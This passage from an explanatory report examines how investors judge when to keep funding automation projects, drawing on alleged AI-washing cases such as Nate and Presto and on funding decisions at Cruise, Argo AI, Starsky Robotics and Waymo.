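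Other results from the same test are less encouraging for a firm that reads scans. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Reading text in images was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased consistent accuracy by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones. The newest models are improving on visual tasks too, though, with consistent accuracy rising from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

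The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed and did not let the models use tools, so the scores do not estimate how often a model would misread an invoice. The way the models failed is more useful to the firm. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistent accuracy came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. The firm could catch many of the occasional errors by having the model read each invoice several times and sending the invoice to a person if the readings differ, but this would not reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

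Average token prices fell during 2026, which makes such repetition more affordable. But the most capable models have not clearly become cheaper, and the cheap models in the test by Kelly and colleagues were much less consistent. A firm that needs the most reliable model may therefore not benefit.

A new model can remove a large part of the remaining work and still leave the hardest part. Suppose a test on a random sample of the firm's manual invoices shows that a new model can handle 60% of them. The manual share would fall from 30% to 12%. On the old curve, with an exponent of 0.5, that drop would have required more than six times the present experience. At the same rate of improvement, going from 12% to 2% would still require experience to grow by a factor of 36. The new model may improve faster than the old software did, but the firm won't have data on this until it has used the model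 for a while.

The new model may also fail on invoices that the old software read correctly. The firm should therefore test it on both easy and hard invoices before switching, and start a new curve afterwards. Growth models fitted to the old data cannot predict a setback because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, even a drastic change in the software does not affect such models until the next failure.

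## Services sold as automated but run by people

Investors can measure how much work remains only if the company gives them honest figures. Several companies have told investors or customers that software did work that people were doing. The cases differ in what the company revealed and what its managers intended:

- *Disclosed human help*: the company tells investors that people do part of the work while it develops the software, and roughly how much. The invoice firm is in this position.
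- *Undisclosed dependence*: investors do not know how much people do, perhaps because the company uses a misleading measure or gives no figure.
- *Fraud*: someone knowingly or recklessly deceives investors about the human work to get their money.

### Nate

Nate was a New York start-up that promised its app could buy goods from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) alleged in a civil complaint that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, completed them by hand.

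In February 2020, an employee of a venture fund asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. According to the SEC, he replied that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the company's target customers and main sites. At the time, people were completing virtually every order. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later.

The fund's employee had also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those people's later orders promptly.

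In 2021 the same fund invested another $5.4 million in a round that raised about $34 million. In June, the month the round closed, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The fund did not know the project was failing, so its second investment was not escalation of commitment, though it might look that way to an outsider. Investing again may have been reasonable on the figures the fund had.

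Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. He allegedly told investors that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases". An honest founder might describe the last few manual cases in the same words, so investors also need to know how many cases are handled manually.

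Nate did try to build the software. Prosecutors say it acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists, but never got the AI to complete purchases consistently. In late 2021 it began to use bots, simple programs that work only on particular websites. In its pitch to early investors, Nate had criticised bots for crashing whenever a shop added a product or changed its design. The bots reduced the share of purchases that people completed manually, but did not bring Nate much closer to software that could buy from any shop.

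In June 2022 the news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI, and the company failed to raise its next funding round. It closed in January 2023. The investors had invested more than $42 million and lost nearly all of it.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), so the account of what happened inside Nate remains an allegation. The law firm reports that the court set a conference for 5 November 2026, and describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement.

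### Presto

Presto Automation sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, describes how the company's own version worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the customer.

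Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff and left out its own workers abroad.

| Measure | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| "Non-intervention" rate claimed in January 2023 | Above 95% |
| Average completed without restaurant staff, as disclosed in December 2023 | 85% |
| Completed without a remote worker, pilot version of June to December 2023 | About 30% |
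| Completed without a remote worker, original version | 0% |

The invoice firm could do the same by counting as manual only the invoices that its customers' staff have to correct. It might then report a manual share of 2% even though its own employees entered 30% of the invoices.

Presto's executives knew about the problem. One warned in January 2023 that the company was giving investors its accuracy rate without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". A year earlier, another had written that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". Until September 2022, every unit Presto had deployed commercially also used another firm's speech technology, and the company had not made this clear. An investor who thought it was paying to finish Presto's own software would not have known how little of it existed.

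Presto received about $49.8 million from a share sale when it went public in September 2022, and raised about $9.5 million more in May 2023. It corrected its statements in stages, and only after learning of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that remote workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it said that this figure came from the few restaurants testing its newest version, and that people handled every order at most of the others.

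The SEC found violations that can be proved by showing only negligence, so the case is a better example of undisclosed dependence on people than of fraud. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but imposed no fine after considering its financial condition and cooperation.

By then Nasdaq had delisted Presto. Presto (2025) announced that a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital, including Presto's former lender, had bought its assets at auction. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that the private company that replaced it received $18 million and kept its staff, customers and main product. These investors bought in a year after the manual share became public, so, unlike the earlier investors, they could take it into account in the price.

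### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to detect what shoppers take, so they can leave without stopping at a till. Amazon financed the project itself, and the dispute is about what work people did behind the system.

The Information reported in 2023 that more than 1,000 people in India labelled images and videos to train Amazon's cashier-free checkout system and double-checked some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which draws on the same reporting, reports about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. To reach the target, Amazon would have had to cut the review rate by at least 93%.

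Many later headlines claimed that workers in India were watching shoppers live. Amazon (2024) called this untrue and wrote that software generates the receipts, while employees label shopping data to improve it. Amazon's account conflicts with the headlines more than with the original report, which described labelling and checking. Amazon acknowledged that workers did both but disputed how many there were.

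Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* that a person may verify a purchase when the software is not confident enough about it. People also check a sample of other purchases before customers get their receipts. Kumar said that this affected a small percentage of receipts but would not give the figure. He thought that 700 in 1,000 sounded high, and that any such number probably combined these checks with labelling done afterwards to train the software for large shops.

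To estimate the remaining cost, it helps to separate the checks needed to produce receipts from labelling for training. The checks are part of the manual share and continue as long as the software is unreliable. Labelling is a development expense that may shrink once the software has learned enough, but it can return because changes to a shop's layout or products may require retraining. Without separate figures for the two, an outsider cannot tell how much of the human work would have gone away.

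In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery shops and replacing it with carts that scan items. Kumar said that customers on large shopping trips wanted to see a running total. The carts were also cheaper, since their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while the cost of cameras and sensors depends on the size of the shop. According to Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024), experts suggested that the system was not improving fast enough to be cost-effective in those shops.

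Amazon went further in January 2026 and announced that it would close all 72 of its Go and Fresh shops, as Nawrocki (2026) reports in *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology*. It still sells the technology to other businesses. Amazon says the number of outside locations using it grew from about 140 in 2024 to more than 360. The company also uses the system in breakrooms at over 40 of its warehouses.

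Amazon therefore stopped paying for the difficult use and continued with the easier one, in small shops where people buy a few items. That choice can be sensible whatever the system cost to develop. But Amazon has not published its profit on the system or the current rate of human review, so the number of locations does not show that the technology pays for itself.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, became the best-known supposed case of people posing as AI, but its documented problem was its revenue figures. Press reports, including Bloomberg's, put its 2024 revenue at about $55 million, a quarter of the $220 million the company had given earlier. It had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025, after a lender seized $37 million from its accounts and left it too little to keep running,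 it announced that it was entering insolvency proceedings.

Bloomberg also reported allegations that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts to make their sales look larger. VerSe denied this.

The story about hidden workers spread on social media after Builder.ai collapsed. In the usual version, 700 engineers in India had pretended to be the company's AI assistant, Natasha. Former employees told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that this was false. The company employed many developers, but they built customers' apps as part of the service, while a much smaller team worked on AI tools.

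In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied mostly on human engineers for work it attributed to AI. A former executive alleged in a lawsuit that the founder had told investors the product was 80% finished when work on it had barely begun. These claims are about exaggerated progress and do not support the story that 700 people posed as an AI.

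False revenue figures can lead to a bad funding decision even if the manual share is accurate. Suppose the invoice firm really processed 2.5 million invoices a year instead of 10 million. Its revenue would be $7.5 million, and its other costs would still be $20 million. Even if the finished software automated every invoice, the firm would lose $12.5 million a year.

### Why concealment defeats the calculation

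An investor who has been misinformed about how much of the work people do cannot estimate the cost of completing the automation, and so cannot apply the forward-looking rule.

Suppose the invoice firm reports a manual share of 30% when the true figure is 90%. Labor then costs $36 million a year instead of $12 million, and the annual loss is $26 million instead of $2 million. The $20 million tranche would run out in about nine months even if the firm spent nothing on engineering. On the earlier learning curve, with an exponent of 0.5, cutting the manual share to 2% would require nine times as much experience from 90% as from 30%.

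The investors would probably notice a $26 million loss, but if the founder recorded the extra wages as research, the investors might expect that spending to end once the software was finished. The cost per case, counting all staff, is a useful check because payroll is harder to fake than an automation rate.

Concealment also removes the benefit of paying in stages. In the earlier example, a $5 million first stage lowered the required chance of success from about 49% to 19%. If the founder can make any result look good, the investors will always pay the other $15 million, and the required chance returns to about 49%. In models of manipulated interim results, the founder usually exaggerates real progress, but according to the SEC, Nate had made almost none.

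Faked demonstrations also harm honest founders, because investors have less reason to trust a project that passes. Suppose half of all projects work, and that working projects pass a demonstration 90% of the time and failing ones 20% of the time. A project that passes then has an 82% chance of working. If one founder in ten has software that does not work and fakes a passing demonstration, and the odds for the other nine stay the same, that chance falls to 68%. Investors may then refuse some good projects, or spend more on checking all of them.

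A company can avoid much of this by disclosing who does the work. It should report how many cases involve any person, including contractors and staff abroad, and distinguish work needed to complete a customer's order from work that only trains the software. It should also identify any outside supplier whose technology performs the main task. Presto had no established process for checking such statements in its filings, and the SEC treated this as a violation in itself.

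### Buying the workers first

The venture firms mentioned earlier, which buy service businesses to automate them, start with a company that does not claim to be automated. The buyer knows from the payroll that people do nearly all the work, so it is hard to conceal how much of it is manual at the start.

TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the venture firm General Catalyst had set aside $1.5 billion for a strategy of this kind. One of its companies, the IT support provider Titan, had automated 38% of typical tasks in pilot programmes. The investor Elad Gil suggested that an owner could raise such a business's gross margin from 10% to 40%. The founders of Gruve, a consulting company, said that a security firm they had bought, then a $5 million business, grew to $15 million in revenue within six months, with a gross margin of 80%.

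These figures come from people who profit if others believe in the strategy. Gil's figure illustrated what might be possible, and Titan's measures tasks in a trial, not wages saved. Gruve's revenue tripled, so its margin may reflect new, more profitable work rather than automation of the old work.

The share of tasks a firm automates can be a poor guide to its profit. In an invented example, a service firm with revenue of $30 million pays $21 million in wages and keeps $3 million as profit. Its new owners automate 38% of its tasks.

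| What happens next | Annual profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall by 38% | $11.0 million | 37% |
| The automated tasks were short, and wages fall by 15% | $6.2 million | 21% |
| Wages fall by 15%, and customers negotiate a 10% price cut | $3.2 million | 12% |

These profits leave out the cost of the automation. In the last case, customers get almost all the benefit, and the owners may never recover what they spent on the software.

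Investors can also mistake growth through purchases for progress in automation. An owner who keeps buying firms with higher margins will report a rising average margin even if automation saves nothing. It is more useful to take the firms the owner has held for at least a year and compare their margins before the purchase with their margins now, counting the engineers' pay as a cost.

Buying a service firm to automate its work makes it easier to stop the project. A firm that was profitable before the purchase can usually keep doing the work by hand if the software doesn't work well enough, so its owners can refuse to pay for the last stage without losing the whole business. They lose some of this protection if they borrowed heavily to buy the firm or dismissed experienced staff before the software could replace them. The purchase price may also become a new sunk cost that they have to ignore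 when deciding whether to fund the last stage.

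## Funding decisions in autonomous driving

Companies that develop driverless vehicles have spent billions of dollars trying to remove the driver while still paying people to help, repair and clean the vehicles. For four of these companies, the public record is detailed enough to reconstruct a major funding decision. None of the four published an estimate of the remaining cost of completing its project.

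| Company | Decision | Spent before the decision | Further money needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | GM stops funding, December 2024 | More than $10 billion | About $2 billion a year, with no published end date | GM absorbs the engineers |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen stop funding, October 2022 | About $3.6 billion committed | Unpublished | Closed |
| Starsky Robotics | Investors abandon a round, November 2019 | About $21 million | $20 million for the next stage | Closed |
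| Waymo | Investors pay, February 2026 | At least $11 billion in announced rounds | $16 billion for expansion | Still growing |

### Cruise

General Motors (GM) bought control of Cruise in 2016, when the San Francisco start-up had about 40 engineers. In October 2021, before it had charged for a driverless ride, GM (2021) told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. GM's own revenue had averaged about $140 billion a year.

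Cruise later set a public target of $1 billion in revenue by 2025. Its revenue would then have had to more than double every year to reach $50 billion in 2030. Waymo, a much larger service than Cruise ever was, gave more than 500,000 rides a week in late 2026. At an assumed fare of $20, that is about $520 million a year, or about 1% of GM's $50 billion figure.

GM described the $50 billion in annual revenue as potential, but a figure that large can justify almost any spending, even under the forward-looking rule. At a 10% profit margin, the business would earn $5 billion a year. Even a 5% chance of ten such years would be worth $2.5 billion, more than Cruise was spending per year when GM closed it.

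The technical evidence was mixed. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in February 2022, before any competitor, and eventually drove more than 5 million miles without a driver, far too few to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) drew on interviews with 11 former employees and contract workers. One said the cars were not ready and an internal database showed too many incidents involving the public. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the launch. They all spoke after a serious crash, which may have affected how they remembered their earlier doubts.

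In that crash, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Cruise car then ran over her, stopped, and dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, described Cruise's expansion plans to analysts. Later that day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then took all its cars off US roads.

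*GM invests another $850M into Cruise as it expands manual operations* (Wessling, 2024) reports that Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers, dismissed about 900 people and cut the annual budget by $1 billion. A former employee told Mathews that GM also offered to buy shares in Cruise at about half their earlier price. GM had therefore accepted that Cruise was worth much less before deciding whether to invest more.

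In June 2024, GM put another $850 million into Cruise, its self-driving car unit. GM had previously given Cruise large sums in advance, but GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, described the new arrangement as "step financing" and "pay as you go", as EV inFocus reports in *GM invests $850mn in Cruise reset*. The money would last into early 2025. In the meantime, GM would review its strategy and look for outside investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *GM gives troubled Cruise self-driving car unit $850M amid strategic review* (2024).

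GM's $850 million payment bought time to find out whether the project was worth continuing, although it also looks like escalation of commitment. The price was reasonable if the review had a one-in-ten chance of finding a plan that would earn GM $10 billion after all further costs. But if GM's managers already thought no plan would work, most of the money was wasted. GM has not published their forecasts from that spring, which would settle the question.

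Cruise was still a long way from restarting its service in autumn 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in October that some of Cruise's safety drivers in Houston had moved to the passenger seat, where they could still stop the car. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in three cities.

GM ended the funding on 10 December, citing growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* reports that Jacobson told investors the company had talked to potential partners but found no option that served its shareholders. GM was spending about $2 billion a year and expected to save more than half of it. According to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*, some outsiders had been interested, but the future cost was more than GM's managers wanted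 to pay.

GM had a good alternative use for the engineers. It already sold Super Cruise, a system that steers the car on highways while the driver watches the road, and Fortune (2025) reported that GM expected about $2 billion a year in revenue from it within five years. GM merged the Cruise team with its own, so it kept some of what the $10 billion had paid for. In October 2025, GM announced that in 2028 it would sell a car that lets the driver look away from the road on highways.

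GM's stated reasons all concern the future, as they should. Whether they were good enough depends on numbers GM did not publish. Suppose continuing would have cost $1 billion a year more than the new plan for six years, or $6 billion in total. If a finished taxi business would have been worth $30 billion to GM, continuing would have been worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded 20%. If competition from Waymo reduced that value to $10 billion, the required chance would have risen to 60%.

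These figures exclude the cost of the fleet. The New York Times reported in 2023 that each Cruise car cost $150,000 to $200,000. At that price, matching Waymo's early 2026 fleet of 3,000 cars would have cost roughly $450 million to $600 million.

Jacobson told investors that the business would need much more money "beyond the $10 billion we have already invested". He may have mentioned the $10 billion only as background, or GM may have added past costs to future ones, as participants in Baliga and Ely's experiment tended to do.

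### Argo AI

Ford and Volkswagen had made a similar decision two years earlier. In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, and expected to bring driverless technology to market widely by 2021. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and a subsidiary the companies valued at $1.6 billion.

Argo was making technical progress. In May 2022 it began running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody behind the wheel. Five months later both carmakers stopped funding it, and it closed.

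Ford said that Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that profitable driverless vehicles were still a long way off. Ford expected an earlier return from systems that assist a human driver, and said it would not necessarily have to develop driverless technology itself.

If other companies were going to develop driverless technology anyway, Ford had a reason to wait, since it could let them pay for the research and buy the result later. In Pindyck's terms, the cost of the technology would then behave more like an outside price than like something Ford could learn only by doing the work. The risk is that the supplier charges a high price or sells only to Ford's competitors.

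Uber's experience shows that waiting can work. It sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a woman in Arizona, as Mathews (2024) recounts in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*. In 2025 it began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its own app in Austin and Atlanta. Volkswagen, by contrast, kept developing a driverless van with another supplier, Mobileye, so leaving Argo was closer to changing suppliers than to ending a project.

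Ford wrote down its investment in Argo by $2.7 billion, which led to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. The write-down is a poor measure of what Ford lost on the project, because much of it cancelled an earlier paper profit. Ford had recorded a $3.5 billion gain in 2020, when Volkswagen's investment raised the value of Ford's stake.

The write-down was also irrelevant to whether to continue, because it used no cash and recorded a loss that had already happened. A manager could still have had a personal reason to keep funding the project if they wanted to put off announcing the write-down.

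### Starsky Robotics

Starsky Robotics, founded in 2015, planned to have software drive trucks on highways and people drive them by remote control between the highway and the warehouse. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, hoped one person could look after as many as 18 to 20 trucks, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*. Because people would still do the hardest driving, Starsky did not need software that could handle city streets.

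By 2019 Starsky Robotics had raised about $21 million. That year it sent a truck with nobody inside on a very short run along a public highway, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020). It also operated ordinary trucks with human drivers, partly to earn revenue while it developed the software.

In November 2019 Starsky was about to close a $20 million round when one investor pulled out and the others followed. Paul Schlegel, who ran Starsky's trucking operations, gave this account in Overdrive's *'Venture capital is a little fickle'*. The company furloughed most of its staff and looked for a buyer. An internal memo listed Tesla, Amazon and Cruise among the interested companies, but none bought Starsky. The money ran out at the end of January 2020.

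The company could not survive on its trucking business. Schlegel said the business had been close to making money, but an email to drivers that December said falling freight rates had forced it to operate at a loss.

Seltz-Axmacher blamed the timing and the cost of rare cases. He argued that as the software improves, engineers find it harder to collect examples of situations it cannot handle, and they need more accurate data to fix each one. In *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*, Crowe (2020) quotes him describing "exponential increases in the cost to improve AI systems". His account agrees with the reliability data from other industries, but he gave no figures, and he had a reason to blame the technology because his company had just failed.

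He also wrote that investors who lose interest in one company usually lose interest in the whole field, but Waymo announced a $2.25 billion round in March 2020, the same month he announced the closure. Schlegel's explanation, that investors wanted to pay for engineers and Starsky had become a company that owned trucks, fits better.

Seltz-Axmacher predicted that nobody else would test an unmanned truck on a highway for about five years. A competitor, TuSimple, did it in December 2021. But TuSimple left the US market two years later, so his doubts about the business were more accurate than those about the technology.

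The investors who refused were probably right that $20 million would not finish the work. TuSimple had already raised about $298 million, 15 times as much, and was still years from its first unmanned run. If Starsky had needed four more rounds after this one, with a 70% chance of raising each, it would have had only a 24% chance of raising all four, even if the technology was certain to work. A limited service on a few short routes might have needed much less, and Starsky's managers still believed in that plan when the money ran out.

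### Waymo

In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, paid for it alone until outsiders first invested in 2020.

| Date | Amount raised | Service at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $3 billion | Driverless rides for a limited group near Phoenix |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | Public driverless rides in one area near Phoenix |
| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | More than 100,000 paid rides a week in several cities |
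| February 2026 | $16 billion | More than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas |

At the time of the first two rounds, the project was more than ten years old and its driverless service covered part of one metropolitan area. An outsider could reasonably have called the funding escalation of commitment. Alphabet kept funding the project, and in July 2024 it promised another $5 billion over several years.

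The evidence was much stronger by February 2026. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. A $16 billion funding round valued the company at $126 billion. Alphabet remained the majority owner, but outside firms led the round, so the valuation is better evidence of the company's worth than one from an inside round would be.

Waymo's valuation still rests mostly on a forecast. At an assumed fare of $20, 400,000 rides a week would bring in $416 million a year, and the investors valued the company at about 300 times that amount. Waymo wanted the money to expand a service that already worked, with plans for more than 20 additional cities, including London and Tokyo, so the investment also differed from a final tranche.

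Alphabet does not report Waymo's profits or losses separately. Its 2024 accounts include them in Other Bets, which lost $4.4 billion on revenue of about $1.6 billion and also contains unrelated businesses, such as a life sciences company. If Waymo lost $4 billion a year, the new funding would last four years, but a rapid expansion could use it up much sooner.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, about a quarter more than in February. Growth was much slower than in 2025.

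Waymo also lost part of its service that month. Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that it had fixed the problem, as Technopolis News reports in *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order covers only California, despite that headline, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere else. This was its second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

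Before the pause, Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and its service on city streets continued (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). More worrying for an investor, the company had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. This resembles Cooper's undiscovered rework, because anyone who had counted freeway driving as complete in February would have underestimated the remaining cost.

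### Comparing the people behind the cars

Cruise and Waymo both removed the driver but kept staff who could help a car from a distance. These staff generally advise the car rather than steer it, for instance by clarifying what its sensors have detected or suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo appears from published figures to need far fewer people than Cruise did, but much of the difference comes from what each company counted.

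In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). These figures make Waymo look more than 60 times as efficient.

The Cruise figure covers operations staff in general, while the Waymo figure covers only remote agents on duty at a given moment. In a letter published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, Waymo describes its agents as a fairly small part of the staff who support the cars. The others include mechanics, electricians, security guards and the people who prepare cars for passengers.

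| Measure | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations workers per car | About 1.5 | Not published |
| Cars per remote assistant on duty | 15 to 20 | About 43 |
| Distance between requests for help | 4 to 5 miles, according to Cruise | Not published |
| Share of driving time with remote help | 2 to 4% | Not published |

The number of cars per remote assistant is the fairest comparison, but it is imperfect because Cruise appears to have counted cars in service, while Waymo counted its whole fleet, including cars that were charging or under repair. If, on average, half of Waymo's cars were on the road, each assistant would have been responsible for about 21 of them, hardly more than at Cruise.

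Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, objected to how people had read the figures. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes his reply that the cars had remote help 2 to 4% of the time, which he considered too little to be worth reducing much further. A spokeswoman added that a car often requested help before it had established that it needed any. By the company's figures, a typical session lasted between 24 seconds and a minute, assuming an average speed of 12 miles an hour.

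Vogt's argument is reasonable for remote help, and Waymo's figures support it. With seventy agents on duty around the clock and 400,000 rides a week, Waymo pays for less than two minutes of agent time per ride, or about 90 cents at an assumed $30 an hour.

The other operations staff matter much more. If Cruise's 1.5 workers per car each cost $60,000 a year, and each car gave as many rides as one of Waymo's, about 19 a day, the labour would have cost about $13 per ride. A company can therefore automate nearly all the driving and still have the labour costs of a service business. An investor who asked only how often the cars needed help would have missed most of this expense.

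The frequency of requests for remote help still matters when a company enters a new city, where unfamiliar roads may lead to more of them. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies in 2026 how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to say, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile had fallen substantially and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. The number of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people, but Waymo did not publish the number that agents answered either.

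Another company, Motional, told the senator that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its requests for remote help in 2022 and now cause about 6%. Motional had improved its software for avoiding obstacles, so the change probably reflects progress. But the share would also fall this much if the number of requests about obstacles stayed the same and other requests multiplied.

Remote help can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one did not.

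### Judging a decision by its result

The results of these cases are weaker evidence than they appear that Alphabet was wise to be patient, or that GM either gave up too soon or finally escaped the sunk-cost fallacy.

Suppose half of all decisions to keep funding such projects are sound, with a 40% chance of success, and half are unsound, with a 10% chance. A success then raises the probability that the decision was sound from 50% to 80%. A failure lowers it only to 40%, because most sound decisions also end in failure.

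Waymo's growth is some evidence that Alphabet was right to keep funding it, but it does not show that every payment was justified. Alphabet made many separate funding decisions over 17 years. Some of the money may have gone into approaches that the engineers later abandoned, and the company might have reached the same point by spending less.

These decisions look easier in hindsight because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In December 2024, GM could see that Waymo was giving well over 100,000 rides a week, but it could not know that the number would pass 400,000 by February 2026 or that investors would then value Waymo at $126 billion. Critics who use those figures against GM are relying on information it did not have. GM's defenders make the same mistake if they cite the freeway ban of November 2026.

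Studying only the companies that succeeded causes a different error, because a success does not show whether the investment was a good one. Suppose that ten companies each spend $10 billion on a project with a 5% chance of being worth $126 billion. Each project is worth $6.3 billion on average, so all ten are bad investments, but there is still a 40% chance that at least one succeeds and its owner looks far-sighted. If the chance of success were 10%, all ten would be good investments, and most of them would still fail.

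Nobody can observe what Cruise would have become with more money, and Waymo is a poor guide to this because it had a longer record and kept its permits. Financial reporting also makes stopping look better for GM, which can report that it saves more than $1 billion a year but not the profits that Cruise might have made. For Alphabet, it makes continuing look better, because Waymo's $126 billion valuation is visible but what else Alphabet might have done with the money is not.

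Closing a project does not prove that its owner ignored past spending, either. GM closed Cruise 14 months after the crash, and that timing is consistent with several explanations. Its managers may have spent those months gathering information they needed to decide. They may have known much earlier that the project was no longer worth its cost, but continued until the lack of a suitable partner gave them an acceptable reason to stop. Or they may have abandoned a project that was still worth finishing because the crash embarrassed them.

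All three closures followed an unsuccessful search for outside money, while Waymo found outside investors four times. The search may have revealed what well-informed people thought of each project, or the lack of money may itself have caused the closures. Stopping a project because it can't attract outside money would have been a risky rule. Alphabet and Google funded Waymo without outside investors for 11 years, and an owner who insisted on outside investors from the start might have closed it long before it carried a paying passenger.

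### Why owners can rightly disagree

GM and Alphabet could both have been right, even if they agreed about the technology. Suppose a project needs another $10 billion and has a 25% chance of producing a business worth $60 billion. Funding it would gain $5 billion on average, so an owner with no other use for the engineers should continue. But a carmaker should stop if it could gain $7 billion by having the same engineers improve the cars it already sells.

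Barra made a version of this argument when GM left the robotaxi business, telling investors that running a taxi service was not GM's core business, according to The Autopian. GM can use part of the technology in the millions of cars it sells. Alphabet had less to gain from stopping halfway because it doesn't sell cars.

A crash can also cost one owner more than another. After Cruise lost its permit, GM's share price fell below $30 for the first time in three years, though a strike was hurting the company at the same time. A carmaker that depends on its reputation for safety should count the risk to that reputation as a future cost of the project.

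The owner's size also matters, though being able to afford a project is not a reason to fund it. In 2021 GM planned to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year on its factories and other capital projects, so the $2 billion it was spending on Cruise equaled about a fifth of that budget. An owner under this strain may have to stop before the work is finished. If the carmaker in the example has only a 60% chance of being able to pay to the end, its chance of success falls from 25% to 15%. The project is then worth $9 billion on average, which is less than its $10 billion cost unless the carmaker can stop early enough to save a good part of that money.

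When owners value a project this differently, selling it to someone who values it more may be the best alternative to finishing it. For example, a company that sells accounting software might pay more for the invoice firm's unfinished system than its present investors could earn from it. GM instead bought out Cruise's other shareholders. This made sense if the engineers were worth more to GM than to any bidder, but GM has not said whether anyone offered to buy the whole company.

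## Which safeguards reduce escalation

Investors learn little from the result of a single funding decision, so they need safeguards that work before anyone knows how the project will turn out. Researchers have tested limits set in advance, a change of decision-maker, and different ways of holding people to account. Most of these tests used business scenarios with no real money at stake. They mainly measured whether people stopped a failing project, so a safeguard that made people stop every project would also have done well.

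### Limits set in advance

In a laboratory experiment, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to reduce escalation. People who set a minimum target beforehand, understanding that they would change plans if they missed it, invested less in a failing plan.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) got a less encouraging result from senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports a strong bias towards continuing and tests five ways to reduce it. The more effective safeguards were a stopping rule that the executives did not write themselves and a new decision-maker brought in when it was time to decide. Better information did not help much, nor did asking the executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own.

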